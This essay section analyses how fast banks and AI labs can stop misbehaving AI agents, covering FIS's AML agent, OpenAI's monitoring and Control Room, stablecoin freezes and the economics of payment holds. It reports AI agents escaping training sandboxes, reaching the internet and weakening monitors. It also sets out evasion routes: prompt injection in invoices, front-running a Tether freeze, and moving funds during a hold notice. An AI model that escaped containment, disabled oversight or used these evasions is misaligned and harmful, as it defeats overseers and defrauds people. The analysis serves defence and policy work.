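Software can also help analysts get through alerts. In October 2026 FIS, a bank software supplier, made its AML (anti-money-laundering) Investigations Agent available to any US bank. According to The Paypers (2026), the product runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It gathers the evidence for each alert, compares it with what is normal for that customer, and recommends a decision. Every statement links to its source, and an analyst has to confirm before a case can close.

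Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design the product and is now deploying it, expects large savings:

| Task | Projected cut in time |
|---|---|
| First review of an alert | More than 90% |
| Deeper investigation of a case | About 98% |
| Writing the report of suspicious activity | More than 80% |

These are projections, not results. The bank compared its current work with what it expects the product to do.

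In the earlier example of a bank with 3,000 alerts a week and time to review 1,000, analysts would have to cut the time per alert by two thirds to stop the queue growing. A 90% cut would be more than enough. If the real cut were 50%, they could review 2,000 alerts a week and the queue would still grow by 1,000.

The 98% figure deserves particular caution. FIS cites research that analysts spend 40% to 60% of their investigation time assembling data, so software that did all of that work would still leave at least 4 hours of a 10-hour case. A 98% cut would leave 12 minutes, which means the software would have to do most of the analysis too. A person with 12 minutes to approve a finished recommendation may not be much of a check.

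Comparing customers with their own history can also miss a hidden shop that an agent has run from its first day. The shop has no honest period to compare against, so its usual revenue will look normal.

### Deciding in advance who can stop an agent

Before anyone can stop an agent, people often have to find someone with the authority to do it. A company can avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand who may stop an agent and which signals are serious enough to justify it. For example, the shop's owner could instruct her bank to freeze the company card whenever spending passes $500 and to ask her afterwards.

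OpenAI has made changes in this direction. Besides the 30-minute rule for pausing severe cases, its August incident plan is meant to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify other organisations or approve a restart.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers tests of those models and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of detection: probes that look for patterns in the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, and an AI investigator that examines the case before people respond.

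When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a flaw in its network settings. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

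Stopping the model was apparently harder. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI now has. Before a model produces any output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the task. The software stores each permission for a short time, so a model can keep running for up to 35 seconds after someone decides to stop it.

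If everything worked, a severe case could go from first action to halt in about 46 minutes: 15 minutes to flag it, 30 minutes for people to decide, and 35 seconds to stop it. A faster switch would therefore save at most 35 seconds.

A monitor can also trigger a stop through Control Room without waiting for a person to decide, but only in cases the system rates as serious. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring twice in October, and that OpenAI detected both cases the same day but neither was severe enough to trigger an automatic stop.

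OpenAI has also tried to lengthen P. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments, which the company tested by having its own models attack them. The models found, among other things, new paths to the internet.

### Freezing stablecoins

Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens held outside banks, because the token's program lets them block an address. In November 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million in its tokens during a US investigation into a fraud and human trafficking group in Southeast Asia. A freeze takes effect everywhere at once, so it is faster than asking several banks to act.

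An issuer still has to learn which address to block, usually from the police or a tracing firm, so the freeze shortens only the last part of R. More than one keyholder has to approve a Tether freeze, and the first approval can appear on the public ledger before the freeze takes effect. A program that watches for that approval could move the tokens in the meantime. An agent can also avoid a freeze by exchanging its stablecoins for ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

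### Who pays for the delay?

Most payments flagged as suspicious are legitimate. FIS cites a 2023 estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts in the industry are false. At that rate, if a bank held 1,000 flagged payments for four days each, it would delay 900 to 950 legitimate ones. Some of the customers affected could lose a sale or miss a payment of their own.

Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments harder, mainly riskier ones such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. It found little evidence of wider harm, and use of Britain's instant payment system kept growing. The changes cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, compared with a £73 million fall in scam losses.

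Freezing an entire account does more damage than holding one payment. In September 2025, small traders in Thailand lost access to their accounts because scam money had passed through them. They may have had no way of knowing where a customer's money came from.

Better detection reduces privacy. A system that links twelve hidden shops has to compare them with everyone else's shops, so it collects data on far more honest customers than dishonest ones. A mandate would show a bank what a business had told its software to do. Monitoring all internal use of a coding tool also records what employees ask it.

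For an AI company, one drawback of keeping time to respond is slower research. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview with the company's research chief, reports that OpenAI has moved 5% to 10% of its computing power away from training.

Delay can also push activity towards routes without checks. British losses to scams involving payments abroad, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule. If the rule caused all of the increase in international scams, its estimated net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, even after allowing for scams that victims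 had not yet reported. An AI agent could switch routes more easily than a human criminal, because it can read the rules of every bank and wallet before choosing one.

### Does a reversible hold need less certainty?

One objection to automated defences is that software is easy to fool. An agent could put instructions to the bank's AI reviewer in an invoice or a payment reference, which is known as prompt injection. Mao and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a system for trade between agents, where an "evaluator" agent decides whether the goods justify releasing the payment. Anyone who compromises the evaluator can influence where the money goes. An agent could also make honest customers look suspicious, so that the bank's software freezes their accounts and its analysts spend their time dealing with the mistakes.

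Automatic stops can do harm even when nobody attacks them. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request to the frontier models used in research until it works again. This default is sensible for an AI laboratory, where an interruption mostly wastes time and money, but it would be dangerous in a hospital. Anyone who can crash Control Room can also stop all the work that depends on it.

Defenders of automation can reply that a mistake matters less if they can undo it. Let p be the chance that a flagged payment is harmful, L the loss that a hold would prevent, and c the cost to an honest customer. The hold does more good than harm on average if pL > (1 − p)c, which means

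p > c / (c + L)

Suppose L is $12,000. If a four-day hold costs an honest shop $100, the hold is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.8%. If a permanent closure costs the shop $6,000, closure is worthwhile only when p is above 33%. With 5% to 10% of alerts correct, the bank should hold the payment rather than close the account, and can use the four days to find out more.

The argument is sound as long as the hold is cheap and someone reviews it in time, but neither is guaranteed. If the payment was for wages, an employee might leave during a four-day delay and not come back once the money arrives. If that delay costs the shop $3,000, the threshold rises to 20%, and the bank should release the payment.

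A backlog has much the same effect. If analysts review only one hold in twenty before it expires, a hold prevents just $600 of loss on average, and even the $100 hold needs a p above 14%. Lowering the threshold for holds also creates more of them, which worsens the backlog. When the four days run out, the bank must release or refuse the payment, often with no more information than it had at the start.

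The reply also treats each payment separately. In Britain the bank normally has to tell the customer that it has delayed a payment and why. If an agent runs 24 shops and receives that notice about one of them, it has up to four business days to move money out of the other 23 shops' accounts.
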